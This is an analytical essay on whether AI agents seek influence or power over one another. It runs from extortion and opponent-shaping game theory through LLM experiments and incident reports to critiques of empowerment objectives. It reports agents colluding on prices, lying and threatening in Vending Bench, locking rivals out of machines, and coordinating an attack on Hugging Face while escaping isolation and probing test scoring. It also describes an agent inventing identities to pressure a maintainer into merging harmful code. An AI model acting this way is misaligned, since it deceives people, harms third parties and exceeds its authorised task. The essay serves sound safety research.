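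It adds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. Extorters then never play one another, and if the other population learns to cooperate fully with them, each extorter gets 3.73. AI agents that buy for companies and AI agents that sell to them could form two such populations. The advantage of generosity is therefore more relevant to agents that all deal with one another, such as the bug-fixing agents at one company.

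### Steering how another agent learns

Press and Dyson worked out by hand how to exploit a partner that learns. Computer scientists later built agents that learn to exploit such partners themselves, an approach known as opponent shaping. Opponent shaping was first developed to avoid mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual outcome when learning agents treat each other's strategies as fixed.

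*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the method LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to increase its reward against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is its expected reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and Δθ₂ is the change the other agent will make in its next learning step. This change depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can choose its own policy partly for the effect it will have on what the other agent learns.

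In the reviewing game, an agent loses 1 point by giving a review and gains 3 by receiving one. Suppose an agent returns a colleague's review with probability a, and never reviews for a colleague that has not reviewed for it. Each review then gains the colleague 3a − 1 points on average, so the colleague will learn to review more if a is above 1/3 and less if it is below. An ordinary learner considers only the point it loses with each review, so it lowers a, and the colleague stops reviewing. A LOLA agent also considers how the colleague learns, so it has a reason to keep a above 1/3.

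How far above 1/3 the agent sets a depends on what it wants and how far ahead it looks. Once the colleague always reviews, the agent gets 3 − a per round and the colleague gets 3a − 1. If a is 1, both get 2. If a is just over 1/3, the agent gets nearly 2.67 and the colleague gets almost nothing, though still enough to keep reviewing. The same ability to steer a learner can therefore lead to either fair exchange or something close to extortion.

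Two LOLA agents tended towards fair exchange. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that they learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with high probability when the other had cooperated and defecting when it had defected. But LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is inconsistent when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several later methods that tried to make LOLA more stable or remove this inconsistency.

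*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called M-FOS, which treats a whole game as one move in a larger game. After each game, the other agent learns from what happened and M-FOS chooses a new policy for the next game. M-FOS tries to increase its total reward over a long series of games (100 in the simplest experiments), and so learns how its present behaviour affects the other agent later. It works without being given the other agent's learning algorithm.

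Against ordinary learners, M-FOS discovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategy on its own. It also learned to exploit LOLA. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS began with tit-for-tat, which taught the other agent to cooperate, and then alternated between extortion and plain defection. When two M-FOS agents learned together, they settled into something like tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues trained them first against ordinary learners and then increasingly against each other, because learning from scratch in pairs was unstable.

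### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents what it describes as the first study of opponent shaping with language models. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model, played 20-round games, writing a single letter for each move. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a count of how often each result had occurred. The shaper could therefore learn how its behaviour in one game changed its partner in the next.

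The researchers tried several games. In chicken, a player gains by going straight if the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. In stag hunt, both players get the highest reward if they hunt a stag together, while hunting a hare is safer but gives a smaller reward. The researchers also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper got its highest reward from mutual cooperation, while its partner had the usual payoffs. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

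| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up with a payoff of 0.10, though it would have got at least 1 by always defecting. It did worse than a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, who gains something by giving in. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again until the shaper was taking nearly everything. When the partner was less inclined to cooperate at the start, the shaper offered cooperation for longer before exploiting the partner.

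When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of past moves, it didn't learn to shape its partner, so the shaper's advantage did not come simply from having more information. How the shaper used its ability to influence its partner depended on its rewards. In stag hunt and the modified prisoner's dilemma, it gained from its partner's cooperation and steered both of them to a better result.

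This is evidence that one language model can manipulate how another learns, but the researchers trained the shaper specifically to do it. They used one small model and games with two moves and no conversation. Most language-model agents don't update their weights after each encounter, so another agent would have less opportunity to shape them. They would become more vulnerable if developers regularly trained them on records of their dealings with other agents. The experiments don't show whether deployed agents use threats or pressure without being trained to.

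### When each form pays

Scarcity gives an agent a reason to shut out competitors, but not the agents it depends on. Two agents that need the same reviewer may each try to block the other's access, but neither gains by disabling the reviewer. Adding reviewers eases this rivalry and makes each reviewer easier to replace, which limits how much any one of them can demand.

Repeated contact makes honesty more valuable. Suppose an agent's influence over a colleague is worth 1 per step, and it can gain an extra 5 now by telling a lie that ends this influence from the next step on. With a discount factor of γ, the future influence is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent gains more by lying if γ is below 5/6 and by staying honest if γ is above it. A small chance of meeting again has the same effect as a low γ. But repeated contact also gives agents the leverage they need for extortion, so it favours lasting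 influence, whether or not that influence is fair.

The ability to leave limits extortion much more directly. Suppose Y could leave X and get an average of w from another agent. X can then use a Press and Dyson strategy only if it gives Y at least w. If w is 1.5, the extortion factor can be as high as 6. If w is 2, it can be no higher than about 2.7, and X's best score is about 3.67. If w is 3, the factor must be 1, so both get 3. An agent that wants to exploit others therefore has a reason to make it hard for them to leave. A company can protect its agents from the greediest reviewers by letting them choose among several.

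The outcome also depends on whether and how the other agent adapts. An agent that improves its own score step by step is easy to exploit because it treats the extorter's demands as fixed. Press and Dyson point out that a player who realises the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Compared with complying, refusing an extortion factor of 3 lowers Y's payoff by about 0.91 per round. If X eventually gave in and cooperated fairly, Y would gain about 1.09 per round from then on. With a γ of 0.9, holding out is worthwhile if X gives in within seven rounds, and with a γ of 0.99, within 78. Refusal also lowers X's payoff by about 2.73 per round, which gives X good reason to give in if it is still learning.

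Refusing to give in to an extortionate player is pointless if that player cannot change its strategy. In Press and Dyson's example, the player has set its strategy and gone to lunch. People seem to respond to whether their opponent can change. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs scored above what mutual cooperation would have given. An AI agent with a fixed policy might therefore extort people more successfully than a person could, because people would have less hope of changing its behavior.

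*Outlearning extortioners* finds that unbending strategies, which refuse to give in to extortion, can lead to fairness and cooperation. But this is harder when extortioners earn extra for beating their partner, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. If X cares only about its lead over Y, it gains nothing by giving in, because a fair result of 3 each leaves it no further ahead than mutual defection at 1 each. Managers who rank their agents against one another would give them the same reason not to give in.

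## Whether language-model agents seek influence as a means

The agents in these games learned what worked over many rounds of play. A language-model agent usually begins a task with no experience of it, but it has already learned from human writing how people flatter, bargain with and threaten one another. If it tries to win over a colleague, it may do so because influence would help with the task, or for a different reason.

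### What would count

Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts praising its reviewer without being told to. If it does this only while the reviewer's approval matters, it is seeking influence as a means. A convincing study therefore needs to include cases where influence would be useless.

The praise could have several other explanations. The agent might be imitating human writing, in which people often praise those who judge their work. It might be playing a role, because a prompt about ruthless rivals fighting for survival reads like the opening of a story, which the model then continues. It might be confused, for example about whether the reviewer is a person or part of a test. Or its developer may have trained it to work with other agents, so that it asks for help and follows requests out of habit.

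These explanations predict different behavior. If the agent is imitating people, it should keep praising the reviewer after the company drops its approval rule. If it is playing a role, it should behave differently when someone rewrites the prompt in duller language but keeps the rule. If it is confused, its behavior should change once someone corrects its mistake. If the behavior is a habit from training, earlier versions of the model should not show it.

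More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent may have learned flattery from human writing and now use it because it works, just as people learn to haggle from their parents and later do it to get a cheaper car. An agent can also seek influence as a means even when it is badly mistaken. If it misreads the staff list and tries to win over the wrong reviewer, it is still seeking influence to get its fix approved.

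Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can link an attempt at influence to a goal. The text may not describe what produced the action, however, so it isn't proof. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) cite recent work that warns against treating such text as a record of thought.

### Agents with instructions to persuade

Sinha and colleagues simulated a simplified New York City with 250 agents, all starting from the same small model, Qwen3-4B. They told 150 agents to reach a destination while avoiding billboards, and the other 100 to talk these travellers into going past the billboards. Agents could not see which side another agent was on. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to a peak of 57.3%. But even in the safest round, 70.7% visited at least one billboard.

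The travellers refused more than 90% of the persuaders' suggestions when they heard them, so most of the visits came later or by an indirect route. Some may have had nothing to do with persuasion, since the measure counts visits regardless of cause. The researchers also asked three other language models to judge the travellers' records. They agreed fairly well on whether a traveller was heading for its goal (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on whether it had resisted manipulation (0.20). So influence can be hard to recognise even with a full record of what an agent did.

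The persuaders sought influence because their instructions required it, so this experiment can't show that agents seek influence as a means. It is still relevant, because influence is more worth seeking when other agents give way easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the company's Claude models. A listener had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the two Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%.

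### Agents that run out of power

Scarcity gives agents a reason to seek help without being told to. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) measures how agents trade ethical behaviour against reward, and it covers complex social violations. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) instead tested a single forbidden act. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take ten units from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described taking from the grid as a major ethical violation.

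The researchers tested 11 models over 570 runs. Some, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Five changed their behaviour significantly depending on how scarce power was. Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 20 times per run when power was plentiful and 31 times when it was scarce. When power was plentiful, the agents had enough to survive without taking anything, so need can explain at most the 11 or so extra uses when it was scarce. Imitation, role-play or greed could account for the rest.

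The agents made little effort to work together, which is more relevant here than their taking power from the grid, because taking power is not influence over another agent. When power was scarce, all four could have survived by taking equal shares of the battery, so each had a good reason to persuade the others to limit their use. Yet under scarcity, a combined score for talking, inviting and sharing fell from 5.6 to 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 3.1 to 0.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If these models had been seeking influence as a means, we would expect the score to rise, though the grid did offer them a way to survive without anyone's help.

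*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) gave agents a more direct way to influence each other, because every agent recommended an action to every other before each round. The five agents, all small models, used energy for every token they wrote. They earned energy by answering exam questions, and if several answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another gave it some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and ran each version five times for 30 rounds.

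In the competitive version, agents chose the same question as another agent about 13 times per run when they could make recommendations and 21 times when they couldn't. Competitive agents were also more likely than cooperative ones to recommend the same question to several others while choosing a different one themselves. An agent can gain by steering rivals elsewhere, because a question worth 800 units pays only 400 if a rival also gets it right. But the same pattern might come from an agent that gives careless advice because it doesn't care about the group. Competitive agents also asked for donations, although no agent gave any in the basic version of the competitive economy.

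In another version, agents could spend ten units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times, and only when competing. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents rarely choose sabotage, but the agents had little reason to choose it. Sabotage used up a turn, and an agent that wanted more energy for itself gained nothing when its rivals had less. The result would have been more informative if the agents had been competing for rank.

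### Agents with rival tasks

Anthropic gave agents a much stronger reason to interfere with one another. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Only one could succeed, so their goals were as opposed as in a constant-sum game. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

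With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine, and disguised their own software as a rival's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent excluding the rest or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked out its rivals and then let them back in.

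Nobody told the agents to seek power over each other, and locking out a rival clearly helped with the task. Some agents also restored access, which suggests that they didn't want control for its own sake. But much of the aggression came from agents mistaking one another for saboteurs, and they often made peace once they realised that they had conflicting instructions. Giving the three agents compatible tasks would show whether they lock others out only when it helps, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

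Several Mythos 5 runs show a subtler kind of influence, in which an agent has power over others because it can set the rules for settling a dispute, even if they accept those rules willingly. The agents agreed to settle their dispute with a speed contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, reasoned that a contest would be fair but would probably favour Rust, and that it should avoid seeming to choose the measure to suit itself. It won, and the others gave up the tasks their users had set them. The agent's written reasoning connects its choice of rule to its own task, which imitation of office manners wouldn't easily explain.

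Agents can also gain by influencing competitors without excluding them. Anthropic instructed three to eight agents to maximise their own profit while selling goods that cost each of them the same. Sellers in this position normally undercut one another until prices are close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, one proposed in the first round that they avoid a price war, and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny.

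The private agreement is good evidence that the sellers sought influence as a means, since each offered restraint in exchange for the same. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices anyway. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a project the same name. Researchers could tell influence from similarity by changing one seller's price at random and seeing whether the others followed.

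Training seems to matter as much as incentives. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money. Claude models in the test lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. Threats were presumably still just as useful in the game, so their usefulness was not enough to make the model use them. This fits Turner's point that reward strengthens habits and need not give a network the goal of getting more reward.

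### When agents fail to use influence

Agents sometimes fail to gain the influence they need to do their task well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. To choose correctly, agents had to recognise that their private knowledge mattered and convince the others. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

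The agents may have failed to speak up, or spoken up without persuading anyone. Either way, these models did not reliably turn useful knowledge into influence. Mythos 5's much better result fits Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that such tendencies grow with skill, though in this test the influence was honest and everyone gained from it.

Status can also be useless. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a computer game, and in some runs it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were about equally bad with and without a chief executive. Anthropic also observes that agents usually enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who will remember them. Such agents have little reason to build prestige, so we shouldn't expect much status-seeking in short experiments between strangers.

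### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security, where each had to break into a program through one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some that were stuck found a shared system where they could leave messages. Over several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as running under reduced safeguards and acting against the goals of their tasks.

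*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows that agents recruited and directed one another. Two of the investigators were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The board began with a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible. Ten hours later, that agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing budget left. The newcomer decided to delegate. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on the work it assigned. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

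Some of these assignments were to recruit other agents. The agents wanted to learn how the test was scored, and some of their experiments would probably make the agent running them fail its own task. Recruiters therefore looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but gave in after another agent reminded it that it had committed, that its own score was already lost, and that the result would help hundreds of others. In the cases the investigators describe, recruiters appealed to promises and the common good and did not threaten anyone.

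A few agents also gained standing, mostly through prestige. The agent that made the main breakthrough in the attack on Hugging Face quickly became one of the attack's coordinators and assigned parts of the work to others. Agents also began to protect their identities. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents started adding digital signatures to their messages so that others could check who had sent them. This is a sensible precaution if others act on a message because of who sent it.

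Agents could also post an order to hold off on an action, or veto another agent's plan. The others often seemed to respect these orders, but the system sometimes failed. One agent invited the rest to veto a risky plan, gave them about 40 seconds to reply, and went ahead when nobody did.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed aimed more at finding out how the scoring worked than at stealing answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. They did not submit them because they believed a second check of their records would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. No such check existed, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks.

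The coordinating agents seem to have sought influence as a means to a passing score. They thought they needed discoveries that no agent could make alone, and nobody had told them to organise the others. The main coordinator also seemed to lose interest in the attack on Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the programs in the test, whereas an agent that valued command for its own sake would have had a reason to continue. The agents were mistaken about the scoring, but they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

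The agents that followed them are harder to explain this way. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues say the agents did so because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments whose results they knew they would never see. Several reasoned that their own chance of passing was already close to zero, so they weren't obeying blindly. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own version shortly before finishing because it decided the risk to its score was too great. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

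Training may explain the willingness to help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned during training to collaborate in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks an important cause was training them as subagents, which work for a coordinating agent. He would worry more if the agents had discovered collaboration as a general strategy while learning to do hard tasks. Developers can change a specific kind of training, but a general strategy could appear wherever it was useful.

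The investigators could not settle this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They spent six days on site and had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated.

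Anderson argues more broadly that an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone, so it has more reason to persuade or coerce others into helping. As agents become more capable, Anderson expects that only the most ambitious goals will still leave them stuck, and that the groups that form will tend to have those goals. The incident supports the first part of this argument, because the agents that looked for help were mostly stuck. It doesn't support the predicted shift towards more ambitious goals, because the group kept to the modest aim of passing a test. Anderson also expects repeated clean-ups to leave the most persistent groups in place, which is a version of the selection argument.

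### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later that month, an agent faced almost the same obstacle as the bug-fixing agent, a reviewer who could refuse its changes, during security challenges that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running on several models. The agent tried to add harmful code to a publicly available software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. This was the worst case among the ten runs, out of 122, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

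According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), the agent first researched the project's maintainers. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that nobody had told it to behave this way. The agent's plan required the maintainer's approval, so influence was a means to an end. The false identities imitated how people usually gain influence in such projects, where a request carries more weight if several people seem to support it.

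AISI's technical paper, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the challenge, it was playing a game in which deceiving characters might be allowed, and its behaviour would tell us less about how it treats people it knows to be real. Either way, it found out who could give permission and then put pressure on that person.

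### Sorting the evidence

The table runs roughly from the results that do least to exclude other explanations to those that do most.

| Result | In favour of influence as a means | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaders in the simulated city | Persuasion served their goal | They had instructions to persuade |
| Bad advice in *The Energy Society* | More common when agents competed | Carelessness about the group |
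| Matching prices without a channel | Profitable for every seller | Copies of a model choose alike |
| Volunteers on the message board | Some expected the research to be useful | Training to help other agents |
| Pressure on the maintainer | The plan required approval | The agent may have thought it was all a test |
| Lockouts between rival programmers | Only one could succeed, and some restored access | Mistaken belief in sabotage |
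| Private agreement on prices | An exchange of restraint for profit | Imitation of human sellers |
| The Rust agent's contest | Written reasoning ties the rule to the task | The reasoning may not be the cause |
| Coordinators on the message board | Delegated to solve a shared problem, then lost interest in a useless part | Training to work in teams |

Given the results near the bottom, some recent models probably seek influence because it helps with a task. None of these results meets the full standard, because none compares similar agents with and without a use for influence. The failures under scarcity and in group decisions are evidence against a general tendency to seek influence, at least in the weaker models.

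### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could put the bug-fixing agent in a simulated company and control the approval rule. In half of the runs, a colleague must approve every fix. In the other half, any fix that passes its tests goes live at once, and the agent knows this. The colleague, the office and the earlier messages are the same in both. The agent can review the colleague's work, praise it, ask an administrator for approval rights, or threaten to cause delays, but each of these takes effort that it could spend on bugs. Partway through each run, the researchers switch the rule. An agent that seeks influence as a means should start seeking it within a few fixes if approval becomes necessary, and stop within a few fixes if approval is no longer needed.

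Experiments should also vary how much an agent must give up to gain influence. Suppose a released fix is worth 1, and a colleague's goodwill raises the chance of release from 60% to 80%. Goodwill is then worth 0.2 per fix. If it lasts for only one fix, the agent should give up 0.1 for it but not 0.3. If it lasts for five, it is worth 1 in total, and the agent should be willing to give up much more. An agent that keeps giving up 0.3 for goodwill that lasts for one fix is acting from habit, has misjudged the odds, or values influence for its own sake.

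To test for imitation, the researchers could make the colleague respond in a way that people don't, for example by approving fixes faster the longer the agent leaves it alone. An agent that copies how people behave at work would keep sending friendly messages, while one that seeks approvals would learn to stop. Rewriting the prompt in several styles would test for role-play. Quizzing the agent before each run on who can approve what and whether the colleague is real would reveal confusion. To test for trained habits, a developer would have to run the same experiment on versions of a model from before and after it was trained to work with other agents.

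The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how common the behaviour is. If agents seek influence in 30% of runs when it helps and 5% when it doesn't, about 35 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 10% and 2%, it would take about 140 of each. Unsanctioned actions appeared in about 8% of AISI's runs, so researchers studying the more serious forms of pressure should plan for the larger number.

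## Whether rewarding agents for others' power removes the drive

An agent rewarded for its own control has a reason to want its colleagues to defer to it. The company could instead reward the bug-fixing agent for how much control its reviewer has. Taking away the reviewer's veto would then lower the agent's reward, which might seem to remove its reason to seek power over anyone. Several researchers have proposed objectives of this kind, and a few have trained simple agents on them.

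### Cannell's proposal

Cannell, who argued that maximising control produces a drive for status, also suggests a remedy in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He would have AI systems maximise the empowerment of people. In its simplest form, with one person, the objective is the expected value of

Σ γᵗE(t)

where E(t) is the person's empowerment at step t. The attraction is that the AI doesn't have to learn what the person wants. If control is useful for most goals, a person with more of it can pursue whatever goals they have. Cannell thinks a selfish and an altruistic agent would be nearly the same machine. Both predict how the world might develop, pick out an agent in each prediction and estimate that agent's empowerment. The selfish one picks out itself and the altruistic one picks out somebody else.

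He accepts that the altruistic agent would also seek power for itself at first, because power would help it to empower people. Suppose it can either start giving a person one bit of control per step now, or first spend n steps gathering resources for itself and then give three bits per step. Gathering is better if 3γⁿ is greater than 1, where γ is the discount factor. The agent should accept up to 10 steps of gathering if γ is 0.9, and up to 109 if γ is 0.99, and during those steps it might look just like a selfish agent.

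Cannell calls this "probably bad news", since people may be unable to tell the two apart by their words or actions. He suggests examining the agent's internal workings and testing it in closed simulations, where the difference might appear sooner. One such test would offer the agent extra computing time that lets it do more for its user in some runs but not in others. An agent that wants power only for its user should collect the extra time only in the runs where it helps the user.

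### Power that nobody spends

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's essay, objected that such an AI would want people to gather resources and never spend them. Suppose a person has saved enough for any one of eight holidays. They have three bits of control over where they go until they pay for a trip they can't change, which reduces that control to zero. The AI therefore does best if they never spend the money.

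It can't freeze the account, because a person who can't spend the money no longer has the eight options. But it loses nothing by persuading them not to want a holiday, since empowerment counts options whether or not anyone takes them. Steiner's more serious objection is therefore that the AI would like to turn people into beings who want only to be powerful. Byrnes made a similar point. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power. He couldn't see how the formula would favour the first.

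Cannell agreed that empowerment favours saving over spending. He would use it only for people's long-term interests and rely on a learned model of their values for the short term. Another commenter replied that the boundary is hard to set, because the AI becomes short-sighted if the cutoff is too early and nobody ever spends anything if it is too late.

On changing people's values, Cannell argued that a superhuman AI would not need to brainwash people into producing wealth, because it could do so more effectively itself. He added that the AI must preserve a person's identity, because its objective concerns that person, and that it would want to give them power over itself. Steiner answered that preserving identity would only be a constraint, and the AI could still change anything about a person that the constraint allowed. Cannell's point about wealth is also hard to reconcile with his essay,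 which describes using "some clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment as fairly easy. If persuasion is that easy, the AI can both produce the wealth and persuade people, so it would seek influence over the people it is supposed to empower.

People also give up options on purpose, as when protesters have themselves tied to a tree. One commenter described an experiment by Du and colleagues in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft and was rewarded partly for the game's score and partly for the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment counted for too much, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that if the craft could run out of fuel and crash, landing safely would preserve more options in the long run. That would stop the hovering, but the copilot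 would still decide when to land based on its own measure of empowerment, whatever the pilot wanted.

Another objection is that empowerment doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. An AI could put a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action would have a different and enormous effect, so the person would have a great deal of empowerment, but they would have no idea how to bring about anything they wanted.

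### Helpers that hold doors open

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested the basic idea before Cannell wrote about it. They trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without any information about the leader's goal. The helper maximises

Σ γᵗC(t), where C(t) = H(S)

and S is the leader's state n steps later. H is its entropy, which is higher when the leader could plausibly end up in many different states. To stop the helper from raising this number just by moving around unpredictably, the researchers calculate it with the helper's own actions taken as given. Unlike empowerment, C depends on how the leader actually behaves, so the helper can estimate it by watching.

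In one small grid, the leader's goal was to reach an apple behind a door that opened only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor that the helper could block. The researchers first trained the leader with a helper that moved at random, then froze the leader's policy and trained the helper. Helpers that looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later steps opened the door in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second.

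But when n was small and γ was high, the helper blocked the corridor. A leader in a dead end has few moves, so a helper that measured choice only a short way ahead kept it out, and the leader never got its apple. This resembles the hoarding that worried Steiner, because the helper preserved the leader's options by preventing it from using them. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method with n set to 1, 3 and 12. It opened the door only at 3 and blocked the corridor at 3 and 12, so none of these values passed both tests.

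Two larger experiments went better. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader earned about as much with the helper as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this is because captures are rare, whereas the measure of choice gives feedback at every step.

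To save computing time, these experiments used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next move. A leader that picks two moves equally often scores one bit, while one that picks one of them nine times in ten scores about 0.47. In principle, the helper could earn more reward by keeping the leader undecided. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the leader had the most choice when it could reach several apples, but it could be a problem with a leader that had a definite goal.

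None of these helpers had resources to gather for itself, so the experiments can't show whether a helper would seek power first, as Cannell expects. But one helper did gain power over the agent it serves. In the grid with the switch, the leader can pass only while the helper keeps the door open. The helper uses this power to help the leader, but its reward gives it no reason to make itself unnecessary. Researchers could test this by adding a wedge that holds the door open permanently but takes a few steps to fit, during which the door is shut. A helper that expects to be available forever should never fit the wedge.

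### What happens to everyone else

When the helpers in the game of tag protected the leader, they also restricted the pursuers, and their reward took no account of that. Pursuers may deserve it, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that helping one person often costs innocent bystanders some of their control too. They define the bystander's loss as

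D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the discounted total of the bystander's empowerment over time. The first J is for an assistant that acts at random, and the second is for one trained to help a user. Here empowerment is the mutual information between three steps of the bystander's actions and the state that follows, given how it actually behaves. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

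The researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, using 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. The researchers trained one version of each assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

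| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes it to prevent them. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander will move at random, so it has already allowed for those movements and has less reason to stop them. The 27% may be too low because the random assistant used for comparison presumably also froze the bystander sometimes, which would make the trained one look better.

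Some assistants harmed the bystander by getting in the way. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others did harm by failing to act, as when a box trapped the bystander in a corner at the start and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

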